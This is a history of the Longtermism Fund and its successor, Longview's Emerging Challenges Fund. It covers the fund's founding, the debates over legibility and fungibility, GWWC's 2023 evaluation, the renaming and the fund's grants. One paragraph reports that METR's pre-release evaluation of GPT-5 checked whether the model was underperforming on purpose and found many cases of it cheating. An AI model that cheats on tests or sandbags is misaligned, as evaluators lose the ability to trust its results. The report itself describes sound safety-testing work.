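# From the Longtermism Fund to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

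## How the Longtermism Fund was set up in 2022

The Longtermism Fund was a charitable fund that let ordinary donors support work on risks from artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy launched it in August 2022. Longview took full ownership in November 2023, when the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and announced its closure in 2026. By then more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million, according to Longview's closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

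### The two organisations and the idea behind the fund

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded GWWC in 2009 to make generous and effective giving a social norm. It is best known for the 10% Pledge, a public commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to the organisations that can do the most good with it. In August 2026, its page *We’re a global community giving part of our income to where it matters most* put the number of pledgers at 11,207. GWWC also recommends charities and funds, and it runs the online platform through which donors gave to the Longtermism Fund.

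Longview normally serves much richer clients. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, and Longview Philanthropy's *About* page describes its business as advising philanthropists on where to give. Both organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good.

The fund took its name from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go. They therefore think special attention should go to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and to global catastrophic risks, a wider category of worldwide harms such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

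A pooled fund collects many people's donations and lets specialists decide where the money goes. *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022), from Giving What We Can (GWWC), compared this to an actively managed investment fund, but argued that expert management has more to offer in charity. Stock prices already reflect most of what experts know, so a stock-picker has little room to beat the market. Charities have no such price, and GWWC judged the best to be ten or more times as good as a typical one in the same field. A fund manager can also ask a charity how much it needs, pay when the money is useful and check afterwards how the charity spent it. GWWC made exceptions to its recommendation for donors with real expertise, or with access to opportunities that a fund cannot legally support, such as political campaigns.

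### The launch of 11 August 2022

In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) said the fund would support work that reduced existential and catastrophic risks, and work that promoted, improved and put into practice longtermist ideas. They named four organisations that would probably have received money if the fund had been making grants that day: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. All four were established institutions whose work an outsider could follow.

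The founders deliberately launched the fund five days before the US publication of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which makes the case for longtermism to general readers. They expected the idea to become "significantly more mainstream" and new readers to want a way to act on it. They thought that changing careers would be the best response for many, but that giving money was the simplest way for most people to start. They also hoped that donors would go on to promote the interests of future generations among friends, when voting and in their choice of work. By late August, Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* listed interviews with MacAskill in *Time*, *The Guardian* and several large podcasts.

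The founders saw GiveWell as a model for how big the fund could become in the best case. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that focuses on global health and moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It raised $595 million in 2021, and the Longtermism Fund and its successor granted less than 1% of that in four years. The fund still had a respectable start, with 295 donors giving over $175,000 by 20 December 2022, when the first grants report appeared.

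The founders planned to make grants about once a quarter. But two days after the launch, Michael Townsend, the GWWC researcher who answered most of the questions under the post, wrote that payouts would probably come twice a year. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the December report, set a target of one report every six months. The second report appeared in August 2023, with an apology for being two months late. Organisations could not apply for money. Townsend said GWWC and Longview would review that choice within the first year. Until then, grantees had to be organisations that Longview had found itself or heard about from its contacts.

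### Who did what, and whose idea it was

GWWC wrote the launch announcement, grant reports and public updates, while Longview did the research and chose the grants. Longview did not run a separate search for the fund. Its staff were already investigating opportunities for the wealthy donors they advised, and they selected the ones that fit the fund's scope. Much of the fund's appeal was that someone giving $50 could benefit from research done mainly for millionaires.

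Accounts of who started the fund differ. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, GWWC's assessment of the fund, wrote that GWWC "initiated" it and then asked Longview to manage the grantmaking because of Longview's reputation and its sympathy with the plan. In the closing notice of 2026, Longview Philanthropy wrote "We launched the fund in August 2022", though it also thanked GWWC for four years of partnership. Longview Philanthropy's website says the two organisations created the fund together. These statements can all be true, since GWWC could have had the idea and both organisations could have launched the fund. Townsend's account is the best evidence on where the idea came from, because it is the most specific and he gave it to disclose that GWWC was evaluating a fund it had pushed for.

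The idea also predated the fund. Staff at EA Funds, which runs several funds for the effective altruism community, had considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund" of their own and, by Townsend's account, dropped it only because they lacked capacity. In a public question session in December 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), the managers of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) asked donors whether the LTFF should have any goals besides making high-impact grants, such as legibility to donors. One manager suggested that EA Funds might create a separate fund for more established organisations.

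### Two tests for a grant

Legibility became the new fund's distinguishing feature. A grant is legible if a wide range of donors can understand the case for it. When the fund launched, this meant that a grantee should have a compelling and transparent case for its cost-effectiveness that most donors interested in longtermism would understand.

The other test was whether an organisation would gain from having many donors instead of one. The founders' example was a group that promotes longtermist ideas to the public, which may be more effective if its money comes from a broad base. A foundation could replace the money from small donors but could not provide that breadth. GWWC had faced this problem itself. Townsend (2022), in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, published six months before the launch, mentioned that GWWC and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation and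 major funder of longtermist work, had agreed to cap the share of GWWC's budget that could come from any single donor.

The founders joined the two tests with "and/or", so as written, an organisation could qualify by meeting either one. But in the discussion that followed, Townsend wrote of a "requirement for legibility". Giving What We Can's later page about the fund, *Longview Philanthropy*, follows the looser reading, describing both tests as reasons to prefer some projects among those that already meet Longview's general criteria.

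The fund also differed in legibility from the LTFF, then the most popular longtermist option among GWWC's members. The LTFF mostly made small and medium grants to individuals, such as early-career researchers, and to young organisations. Such grants can be excellent but hard for people outside the field to understand, and the LTFF's managers had chosen not to let that constrain them. Townsend and colleagues called the LTFF an excellent choice for donors with a lot of background knowledge. The Longtermism Fund was for donors without that background, and it would favour larger organisations and explain its grants to people new to the field.

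### Fungibility

Large, well-known organisations with a clear case for support tend to have large funders already. This led to the most technical worry about the fund, which was that donations made through it might be fungible. A donation is fungible to the extent that it leads other funders to give less to the same recipient and spend the money elsewhere.

In a hypothetical case, a biosecurity institute needs $500,000 for next year, and a foundation intends to pay all of it. The Longtermism Fund then gives the institute $100,000. The foundation's staff notice and cut their own grant to $400,000. The institute still has $500,000, and the foundation spends its leftover $100,000 on the next project on its list. The fund's donors think they have paid for biosecurity research, but the effect of their donations was to fund that other project.

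How much this matters depends on two quantities. Let *f* be the share of the donation that displaces other money, and let *v* be the good that the displaced money does per dollar in its new use, relative to the original recipient. Each donated dollar then keeps this much of its apparent value:

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *v*

In the example *f* is 1, so if the next project is 80% as good as the institute, a dollar does 80 cents' worth of good. If the foundation had cut its grant by only $60,000, and the institute could use the extra $40,000 equally well, a dollar would do 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 88 cents' worth. With the same cut, that would fall to 46 cents if the next project were only 10% as good as the institute (*v* = 0.1).

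The loss can be severe in practice. For a programme of preventive malaria medicine, GiveWell's *The fungibility question* estimates a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would otherwise fund the programme. It values the money displaced from one of them, the Global Fund, at about 14% of the programme's own worth. If that value holds for both funders and nobody else reacts, then by the formula a donor gets about 83 cents of value per dollar in Sokoto and 44 cents in Togo.

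The Longtermism Fund's founders accepted that *f* was high, writing that major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less. Their main reply was, in effect, that *v* was high too. They expected money freed at Open Philanthropy or among Longview's other clients to go to similar work, and considered that a good result. They warned that anyone who did not share those funders' values might not want to donate. Townsend had made a related argument about global health earlier in the year. Open Philanthropy's global health staff try to equalise the value of the last dollar across everything they fund, so a dollar that returns to them should in theory lose little value. He said he was less sure of this point.

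The founders' other replies varied in quality. They said that as the fund grew, it might pay for its own grantmaking staff, who could find projects that nobody else would have funded, and this would lower *f*. Small donors could also take over funding the organisations that want a broad base of donors, which would free foundations to fund more unusual work. Both hopes are reasonable, but they depend on the fund becoming larger than it was then. The founders also pointed out that the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round, which they took as a sign that good work was going unfunded. A low acceptance rate shows that many people applied, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the other 96%. Finally, they argued that a fund helps individual donors coordinate through experts. This is a good argument for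 pooled funds in general, but it doesn't reduce the displacement.

So the case for the fund depended heavily on trust in other funders. Townsend drew the same conclusion in the 2023 evaluation. Since so many of the fund's grants displaced other funding, he looked at all of Longview's grantmaking, not just the fund's own grants.

### Two objections from the launch discussion

Nuño Sempere, a frequent critic of effective altruist projects, asked whether the best opportunities would pass the legibility test. He suspected they might not, in which case the fund would attract more donors to longtermism but direct their money away from the best opportunities.

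A commenter, Linch, answered that a skilled grantmaker who found a brilliant but obscure project could pass it on to another funder. Caleb, from EA Funds, thought that the LTFF and an FTX programme that gave individuals money to regrant already served obscure projects well. Townsend agreed with both and reported that staff at Open Philanthropy had liked the plan. He did suspect that some of the LTFF's smaller grants would be more cost-effective than the new fund's typical grant, but he saw plenty of legible work to support and expected some organisations to prefer money from a fund with many donors.

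These replies answer Sempere only as long as someone else funds the obscure projects. FTX collapsed in November 2022, three months after the launch, which ended its regranting. The LTFF lasted until 2026. Townsend withdrew his suspicion in a footnote to the 2023 evaluation, explaining that he now understood both funds better. But nobody had shown that Sempere's hunch was wrong. The evaluation still acknowledged that a legibility rule can exclude high-impact options, and it found no good reason to rank either fund above the other.

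Sempere's other objection was that the announcement promised expert grantmakers, but none of the managers named on the fund's page seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. He thought AI grants were especially hard to judge. Townsend replied that everyone at Longview would contribute, and that outside the managers' own fields, "such as in AI and Bio", they would rely heavily on specialists elsewhere, including at Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. This more or less conceded Sempere's point. It also meant that on two of the fund's three main risks, donors would be relying on Open Philanthropy's judgement twice, for the choice of grant and for the use of any money the grant freed.

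The 2023 evaluation provided better evidence. Longview showed Townsend its full list of outside advisers, which was longer than he had expected, and in many of the grant files he could see those advisers arguing for and against a decision. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two independent experts and the previous funder, and its own staff had engaged closely with the details. Townsend acknowledged that GWWC's researchers were not specialists in these fields either, that they had about ten working days for each organisation, and that they had to take the word of Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises behind that technical grant.

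## The handover to Longview and the new name in November 2023

GWWC's researchers lacked expertise, but their conflict of interest was a more awkward problem, because they were evaluating a fund that GWWC had started and publicised. In 2022 GWWC had announced that it would begin evaluating the charity evaluators and grantmakers whose advice it passed on to donors. The first round included the Longtermism Fund because GWWC recommended it. GWWC dealt with the conflict by handing the fund over to Longview.

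### The last week of November

Giving What We Can (GWWC) still called the fund "Longview's Longtermism Fund" when it published its first evaluations. It published *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (2023) within days, on 27 November. That evening Tom Barnes, one of the evaluation's outside reviewers, was already discussing the new name on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, 2023). GWWC wrote to all the fund's past donors on 28 November. The change is easy to misdate to 2024, the first full year under the new name.

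Townsend explained in the evaluation that Giving What We Can (GWWC) now judged grantmakers and wanted to reduce its conflict of interest in judging this one. GWWC later wrote on its page about the fund that it had stepped down to reach "a more impartial decision" on whether to recommend the fund.

GWWC decided on the handover partway through the evaluation, which fits this reason but was too late to achieve everything GWWC wanted from it. Townsend, the report's main author, had also helped write the launch announcement and had defended the fund in the comments. Both organisations were projects of the same legal entity, the charity Effective Ventures, and remained so after the handover. Giving up the fund left GWWC with less to gain from a favourable evaluation, but its researchers were still assessing a fund that had been their own idea.

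Impartiality may not have been the only consideration. Townsend mentioned in a footnote that when the evaluation began, GWWC was unsure about the fund's future and was considering "various options", which he did not list. Even after Longview agreed to take over, GWWC was slow to decide whether it was evaluating the fund or all of Longview's grantmaking. Townsend called this delay a mistake.

### What GWWC found

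Giving What We Can (GWWC) had asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they would consider relying on if GWWC reviewed them positively. Longview received six mentions, more than any other organisation except the Happier Lives Institute. According to GWWC's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the researchers began each evaluation with general questions and a request for documents. They then identified the questions that would decide the recommendation and discussed them with the organisation until they felt able to justify an answer.

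For several of the fund's grants, Longview showed GWWC almost all of its internal reasoning. For the others, GWWC saw only what Longview had written for donors, which usually left out some of the considerations. GWWC also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations. But it saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then turned down, which is a real gap because much of a grantmaker's skill lies in deciding what to reject.

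Most of what Townsend did see impressed him. Longview's staff informally ranked the candidate projects and funded the highest-ranked ones, unless saving the money or offering the project to another funder looked better. They made part of one grant conditional on how the first year went.

The best check on Longview's judgement came from an older grant, made outside the fund, to an organisation that GWWC's researchers knew well. Longview had forecast what the organisation would achieve, and GWWC could compare the forecasts with public information. The organisation had done at least as well as Longview expected. The weaknesses were that the grant file contained nothing negative about the track records of the people involved, and that Longview had not fully checked its own forecasts.

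Several funders had wanted to support that organisation, which can lead each to hold back in the hope that another will pay. Longview had calculated its share in a way meant to avoid this, but it had blacked out the calculation in GWWC's copy. Townsend was confident that Longview coordinated with other funders, but warned that he had not checked detailed examples. This left one of the most important premises largely unverified, since the fund's donors were relying on those funders to spend displaced money well.

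The investigations were also uneven. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. At least one file had very little explanation of the grant's size. Some files contained far more reasoning than others, though the longer ones were mostly for larger grants, which is a sensible use of staff time.

Longview also had no fixed bar, such as a minimum score, that a project had to clear, whereas the LTFF did. A ranking shows which project is best but not whether it is good enough to fund, so Longview had to decide that case by case. It persuaded GWWC that this was reasonable for a funder making few grants, because maintaining a scoring system would take time away from finding and assessing projects. Longview would reconsider if its grant volume grew.

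GWWC's most pointed criticism was of its own work. Longview had discussed possible downsides in almost every file where Townsend could see the internal reasoning, but GWWC left them out of the public grant reports it wrote. This matters more than it would for most funds because legibility was the Longtermism Fund's main selling point, and donors could follow the argument for each grant but couldn't see the argument against it. The LTFF published less about its grants, but what it published was more even-handed. Townsend urged Longview to do better than GWWC had.

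### A tie with the Long-Term Future Fund

GWWC recommended both funds because it could not justify ranking one above the other. Townsend wrote that GWWC had been unable to make any useful comparison of their cost-effectiveness, so recommending both did not mean it had found them equally good.

Some of the differences GWWC did find favored Longview, and others favored the LTFF. Longview's process needed less improvement. The LTFF was slow to answer applicants and recorded too little of its reasoning, largely because it had too few staff for the growing number of applications. But money given to the LTFF was more likely to pay for something that nobody else would have funded. To rank the two, GWWC would have had to weigh the value of Longview's more careful selection against the greater chance that donations to it would displace other funders' money, and it had no good way to do so.

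The recommendation also meant only that GWWC knew of no clearly better option among those it had evaluated. It had evaluated two in this field, and had not yet looked at the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors. GWWC had at first wanted evaluators that reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, until outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that standard, taken literally.

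Townsend called the exercise a "minimum-viable-product attempt" and expected later rounds to improve on it. But *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* still listed re-evaluating the ECF and the LTFF among the next priorities, and in February 2026 Giving What We Can was still recommending the ECF based on the 2023 report.

### What changed and what stayed

According to Townsend, the handover was not a "material change" to the fund's grantmaking. This was fair, because Longview had chosen every grant from the start. Longview gained ownership of the fund and responsibility for its reports and public updates.

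Longview's ownership of the fund meant controlling it more than holding its money. GWWC kept the platform through which people donated. According to a copy of Longview's fund page on the grants database Granted AI, donations made through GWWC's website were legally donations to GWWC, which paid out the money on Longview's recommendation.

GWWC also became a major source of the ECF's money. In the same week as the handover, it launched three funds of its own, one for each broad cause, including the Risks and Resilience Fund for global catastrophic risks. Donors had often been unsure which of several top-rated funds in the same field to choose, so GWWC wanted to offer a single default that would follow its latest research without any action from them. It planned to split the new fund's money equally between the ECF and the LTFF.

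This was somewhat circular. GWWC wanted a default option that a wide range of donors could understand, and it had asked Longview to run one in 2022, so it is not surprising that the ECF met the specification. Townsend disclosed the connection but still counted the similarity in the ECF's favour.

Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists the transfers. The ECF's half came to about $55,600 plus £7,900 in the first round, early in 2024, and about $50,400 plus £33,400 in the second, that summer. From October 2024 to June 2026 the ECF received a further $619,456, £174,895 and €61,088. More than half of the dollar amount arrived in a single transfer in July 2025.

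The even split lasted, with the LTFF receiving exactly half of the total in each of the three currencies from October 2024 to July 2026. The two shares could differ a lot in any given month. In December 2025, for instance, the LTFF received $376,775 because a merger involving EA Funds had held up several months of payments.

The ECF received roughly $1.07 million in total from GWWC's fund, at about $1.30 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro. That equals around 30% of everything the ECF had granted by the time Longview announced the ECF's closure, although some of the latest transfers were probably still waiting for the final grant round. GWWC had stepped back for the sake of independence but continued to supply a large part of the ECF's budget.

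### Why "longtermism" went

Townsend's evaluation mentions the renaming but gives no reason for it. Longview Philanthropy gives none either, noting in one line of its 2024 report post that the ECF "used to be called the Longtermism Fund". An explanation may have appeared in GWWC's 28 November email to donors or in Longview's December 2023 grants report, but without one, any view of the motive is an inference.

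Barnes had noticed effective altruist organisations talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks. He listed the fund's new name as an example, along with a team at Open Philanthropy that had dropped "Longtermism" from its title. He guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the shift. He welcomed the extra money he expected it to bring in for reducing these risks, but it made him uneasy. He thought it was "somewhat deceptive" for people to want others to support a cause for one reason and advertise it with a different one.

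Townsend replied the next day that GWWC had stepped down to evaluate Longview more independently, "rather than brand association". This explains why GWWC left, but not why the fund's name changed. GWWC had also renamed the relevant part of its own website, from "Safeguarding the long-term future" to "Reducing global catastrophic risks". Townsend denied that PR was the reason and said GWWC wanted a term that would include people with different motives. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said that her own preference for talking about catastrophic risks was not mostly about PR either, and that she had drafted her argument for it in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed. Neither Townsend nor Zabel was speaking for Longview.

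Another commenter, Vanessa, rejected the premise. She worked on technical AI safety but was not a longtermist, and she expected more people like her to join the field, so to her a broader label meant a broader coalition, not just better publicity. Barnes asked whether someone who gave longtermism almost no credence would really do more good by donating to AI safety than to global health or animal welfare. The charge of deception depends heavily on the answer. If it is yes, the new label drops a premise the argument never needed, but if it is no, people are being recruited with an argument that fails on its own terms. Vanessa said yes, and Ian David Moss, of the Effective Institutions Project, agreed. He reported that in his organisation's rough estimates, preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even over ten years, for donors who could accept a lot of uncertainty. Barnes guessed no,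 though he had not done the numbers.

In 2023 it was unclear whether dropping the word "longtermism" would help. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which runs surveys on such questions, commented on Barnes's post that he knew of no direct test. Rethink Priorities later ran some. In one pilot, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of terms, their descriptions, or both, and longtermism did poorly in all three versions. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions on a seven-point scale. Longtermism averaged 4.75, which is above neutral but below global catastrophic risk reduction (5.95) and AI safety (6.00). The researchers warned against reading too much into one wording of each idea. They did not test "emerging challenges", and their results came too late to influence the renaming.

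The fund's descriptions of itself are better evidence, because they show what else disappeared along with the name, and when.

| Date | Purpose of the fund as GWWC described it |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Reducing existential and catastrophic risks; promoting, improving and implementing longtermist ideas |
| April 2024 | Safeguarding the long-term future of humanity by reducing existential and catastrophic risks |
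| November 2024 | Safeguarding the long-term future; addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies" |
| February 2026 | Addressing global security risks from emerging technologies |

The aim of promoting longtermist ideas was the first to be dropped, and it was gone by early 2024, when Longview described the ECF's plans to donors of the Risks and Resilience Fund. This reduced the fund's stated scope, which is slightly at odds with Giving What We Can's assurance that nothing material had changed. In practice very little was lost. The fund's old name had described its founders' motivation better than its work. Giving What We Can's list of the fund's first nine grants put only one under promoting longtermist ideas, and the recipient, a team at Rethink Priorities, had changed its name from "General Longtermism" to "Existential Security".

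The phrase "safeguard the long-term future" stayed in use much longer. The sentence Giving What We Can (2022) had used to introduce the fund in its newsletter was still on the fund's page in April 2024, with only the name changed. By November that year, Giving What We Can had shortened the sentence and put the security wording beside it. It had also cut the word "longtermist" from a sentence about the organisations Longview looked for, but it left "other longtermist projects" in an answer about fungibility, and that phrase was still there in February 2026.

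The change was too slow and careless to look like an attempt to hide the fund's longtermist motives, and Longview was open about them elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* still had the heading "Grantmaking to positively influence the long-term future" in April 2026. A narrower version of Barnes's guess fits better. Longview may have thought "longtermism" was a poor name for a fund aimed at the general public while remaining quite open about the idea. Longview probably adopted the language of security later to bring the fund into line with the rest of its work, since by the time of its 2024 report it was describing its core priority as "safely navigating emerging technology".

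Longview Philanthropy later used the new vocabulary for the fund's history as well. In its 2026 closing notice, it wrote that it had launched the fund in 2022 to support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies". The fund's aims were worded differently in the launch announcement and included spreading longtermist ideas.

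## The fund's AI grants before and after the handover

Townsend had told donors that the handover involved no material change to the fund's grantmaking, and the grants made before and after November 2023 are a partial test of that claim. AI's share of the money had already risen before GWWC left, and it probably rose again by 2025. The kind of AI work funded changed more than AI's share did. Longview moved from funding mostly research and testing to funding mostly policy work in 2024, and then funded a mixture of the two.

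### Every grant through 2024

The amounts for December 2022 and August 2023 come from Giving What We Can's grant reports, and the later ones come from Longview Philanthropy's post announcing its 2024 report. For the first two rounds, the last column follows the focus areas Giving What We Can assigned to each grant.

| Round | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | AI grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Students, researchers and infrastructure | $70,000 | Yes |
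| December 2022 | SecureBio | Biosecurity research, an air-cleaning trial and a policy unit | $60,000 | No |
| December 2022 | Rethink Priorities | Research on existential risks | $30,000 | No |
| December 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear policy and fellowships | $15,000 | No |
| August 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | Tests for dangerous AI capabilities | $220,000 | Yes |
| August 2023 | Harvard University | Research on how AI systems work internally | $110,000 | Yes |
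| August 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Workshop on discouraging state bioweapons programmes | $100,000 | No |
| August 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Part of a research director's salary | $80,000 | No |
| August 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Workshops on how nuclear wars could start | $52,000 | No |
| December 2023 | FAR.AI | Research on weaknesses in advanced AI | $100,000 | Yes |
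| December 2023 | Blueprint Biosecurity | Research on germ-killing ultraviolet light | $50,000 | No |
| December 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | Research on bias in nuclear decisions | $20,000 | No |
| 2024 | Six EU civil society organisations | Expert input to the EU's AI rules | $733,000 | Yes |
| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence | $210,000 | No |
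| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Placing technical experts in government | $150,000 | Probably |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice on AI and biosecurity policy | $150,000 | Partly |
| 2024 | Pacific Forum | Unofficial talks between US and Chinese experts | $50,000 | Unclear |

Longview's post dates the FAR.AI grant only to 2023, but it almost certainly belongs to the December round. Longview listed eight grants for that year, and five of them match GWWC's August report. The copy of Longview's fund page on Granted AI mentions one other grants report from 2023, for December, which would cover the remaining three grants: FAR.AI, Blueprint Biosecurity, and the Brown and Oregon project. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, also puts FAR.AI in the December round.

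AI grants made up $70,000 of the $175,000 the fund gave out in December 2022, or 40%. Their share rose to 59% in August 2023 ($330,000 of $562,000) and was again 59% in December 2023 ($100,000 of $170,000).

The 2024 grants totalled $1,293,000, and AI's share depends on how two of them are classified. The EU organisations and Horizon together received $883,000, or 68%. Including the whole grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would raise that to 80%. But Horizon's grant may also be only partly for AI, since Longview describes it only briefly and names no particular technology. If only the EU grants count, AI's share was 57%, slightly lower than in either 2023 round. Counted this way, AI received 54% of the fund's money before the handover and 57% from then until the end of 2024.

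All these figures depend heavily on a few large grants. Without the grant to ARC Evals, AI's share in August 2023 would have been 32%. Without the EU grants, AI's share of the remaining 2024 money could have been between zero and 54%, or slightly more if the Pacific Forum talks covered AI.

Longview marked some of the amounts with asterisks. The marked 2023 amounts probably don't include other funders' money. An asterisk on those grants means that a partner or Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund gave something extra, and the marked amounts for METR, Harvard and the Carnegie Endowment equal what the fund itself had granted in August. Among the 2024 grants, only Pacific Forum's has an asterisk. Longview's partners helped fund that project, so the ECF may have paid less than $50,000, but leaving the grant out would raise AI's share by only two to three percentage points, depending on which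 grants count as AI.

Biosecurity funding changed more sharply in 2024. The fund had made four biosecurity grants, totaling $290,000, in its first three rounds. In 2024 it made no grant for biosecurity alone, and the only grant that clearly included biosecurity was the mixed one to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Nuclear policy fared much better. The Council on Strategic Risks had received the smallest grant of the first round, and its second grant was 14 times as large.

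### Testing AI systems and looking inside them

The fund's first AI grant went to a conventional choice, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley. The center works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Longview chose it for its record of training alignment researchers and building the academic field.

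ARC Evals received the largest grant before the handover, $220,000, mainly for staff. It was then a project of the Alignment Research Center and is now a separate organisation, METR. Giving What We Can described the approach behind its work as testing large new AI systems for potentially catastrophic abilities before release and, if a system has them, requiring its developer to provide strong guarantees of safety. ARC Evals worked mainly on the testing. It had already partnered with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-4 and with Anthropic to evaluate Claude, and it needed millions of dollars for the following 18 months.

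According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a joint project with the research organisation RAND raised about $38 million. About $17 million of that was for METR, 77 times the fund's grant. The fund's money arrived 14 months earlier, when ARC Evals was new and short of funds, so each dollar may have mattered more. But METR's later fundraising success makes it more likely that another donor would have supported it if the fund had not.

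METR continued the kind of testing that the fund had supported. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions designed to reveal whether the test results might be misleading, and its answers made METR more confident in the results. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models. This is a good record for a grantee, but the work came two years after the fund's grant, and METR had received many larger donations since then.

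The Harvard grant funded interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas planned to spend most of the $110,000 on a computing cluster and on graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Longview relied on excellent reviews of their earlier work. They aimed to locate specific concepts and facts within a neural network, which could eventually let people check a system's reasoning without trusting its own account. Longview later summarised the result as an investigation of language models' "beliefs and guardrails".

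FAR.AI, a research non-profit, studies how very capable AI systems fail. In its best-known work, its researchers and their collaborators trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human at the board game Go, by steering it into positions it badly misjudged. The opponent was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. So a system can be superhuman on average and still make gross errors that an adversary can exploit, which is worrying if the system guards something important. The first of these Go results appeared in 2022, so the fund's grant can only have supported later work. Longview summarized the outcome by saying that FAR.AI "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI".

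Both Harvard and FAR.AI had a much larger funder within months. The grants list of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, includes $1 million in January 2024 for AI interpretability, controllability and safety research at Harvard, and $645,750 for FAR.AI. The Harvard money probably went to the same group. These grants support the founders' warning that much of the fund's giving would be fungible, because Open Philanthropy evidently wanted to pay for similar work. They don't show that Open Philanthropy gave less because of the fund's grants, and both recipients may have had uses for all the money.

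Longview's one-line summaries of grant outcomes are also weak evidence of impact. Longview wrote that the grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". The grant was for a workshop and a list of recommendations, and the convention dates from the 1970s, so Longview presumably meant that the project influenced later discussions about the treaty. If its other summaries are equally compressed, they are a more reliable guide to what grantees worked on than to what changed as a result.

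### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is a law that includes duties for companies providing general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It entered into force in August 2024 and left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, described the Code as close to a standard, though technically not one, that helps companies comply with the Act. Following the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must still meet the Act's duties.

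The drafting began in autumn 2024, and the organisers invited civil society groups as well as companies. Longview gave six of these groups a total of $733,000 under the heading "Emergency Support". Longview explained that expert advice on implementing the law was important and easy for donors to understand, that the groups needed several sources of funding to be credibly independent, and that the fund could pay them quickly. It wanted these grants to be examples of the fund's strategy.

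These grants fit the fund's original idea unusually well. A company with billions of dollars at stake can send lawyers to every drafting session, while a small non-profit may have to choose between attending and doing its other work. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) raised the question of how those who design and enforce such rules should deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful corporations. Any plausible answer includes advisers with no financial ties to those corporations.

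The independence argument has a limit, however, because Longview controlled the ECF's spending. More than 2,000 people may have contributed, but a grantee still received one payment from a single pool. Having many donors protects a grantee from depending on one rich person's opinions or business interests, but a grantee without other funders still depends on Longview's judgement.

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* reported that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had approved the Code as meeting the Act's requirements. They approved it in the week before the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Chatham House thought the Code would be valuable for regulation beyond Europe, and urged the EU's AI Office to help regulators elsewhere learn from its successes and shortcomings.

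The Code's approval does not show how much credit the six groups or their grants deserve. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, including model developers, academics and representatives of national governments. To credit the grants with a result, one would need to know which provisions the groups proposed or defended, and whether they could have taken part without the money. The case for the grants therefore still rests mostly on the argument Longview made in advance, that independent experts with time to spare were likely to improve the text.

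### The 2025 grants

*Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) reports $1.5 million in contributions for the year and six grants, described by theme. The policy grants supported AI governance work in the United States and Europe, including training and placing experts for government, and US-Chinese discussions of AI and arms control. The research grants went to groups studying what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up the misuse of biology, and how rapid progress might affect society. The Longterm Wiki lists one likely recipient, Panoplia Laboratories, which assesses the potential for such misuse, but gives no amount.

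The grants in the table add up to $2.2 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's closing notice, the total over the fund's whole life was more than $3.5 million. That leaves at least $1.3 million for 2025 and for any grants made in 2026 before the notice. If nearly all of it went to the six organisations, they received a little over $200,000 each on average.

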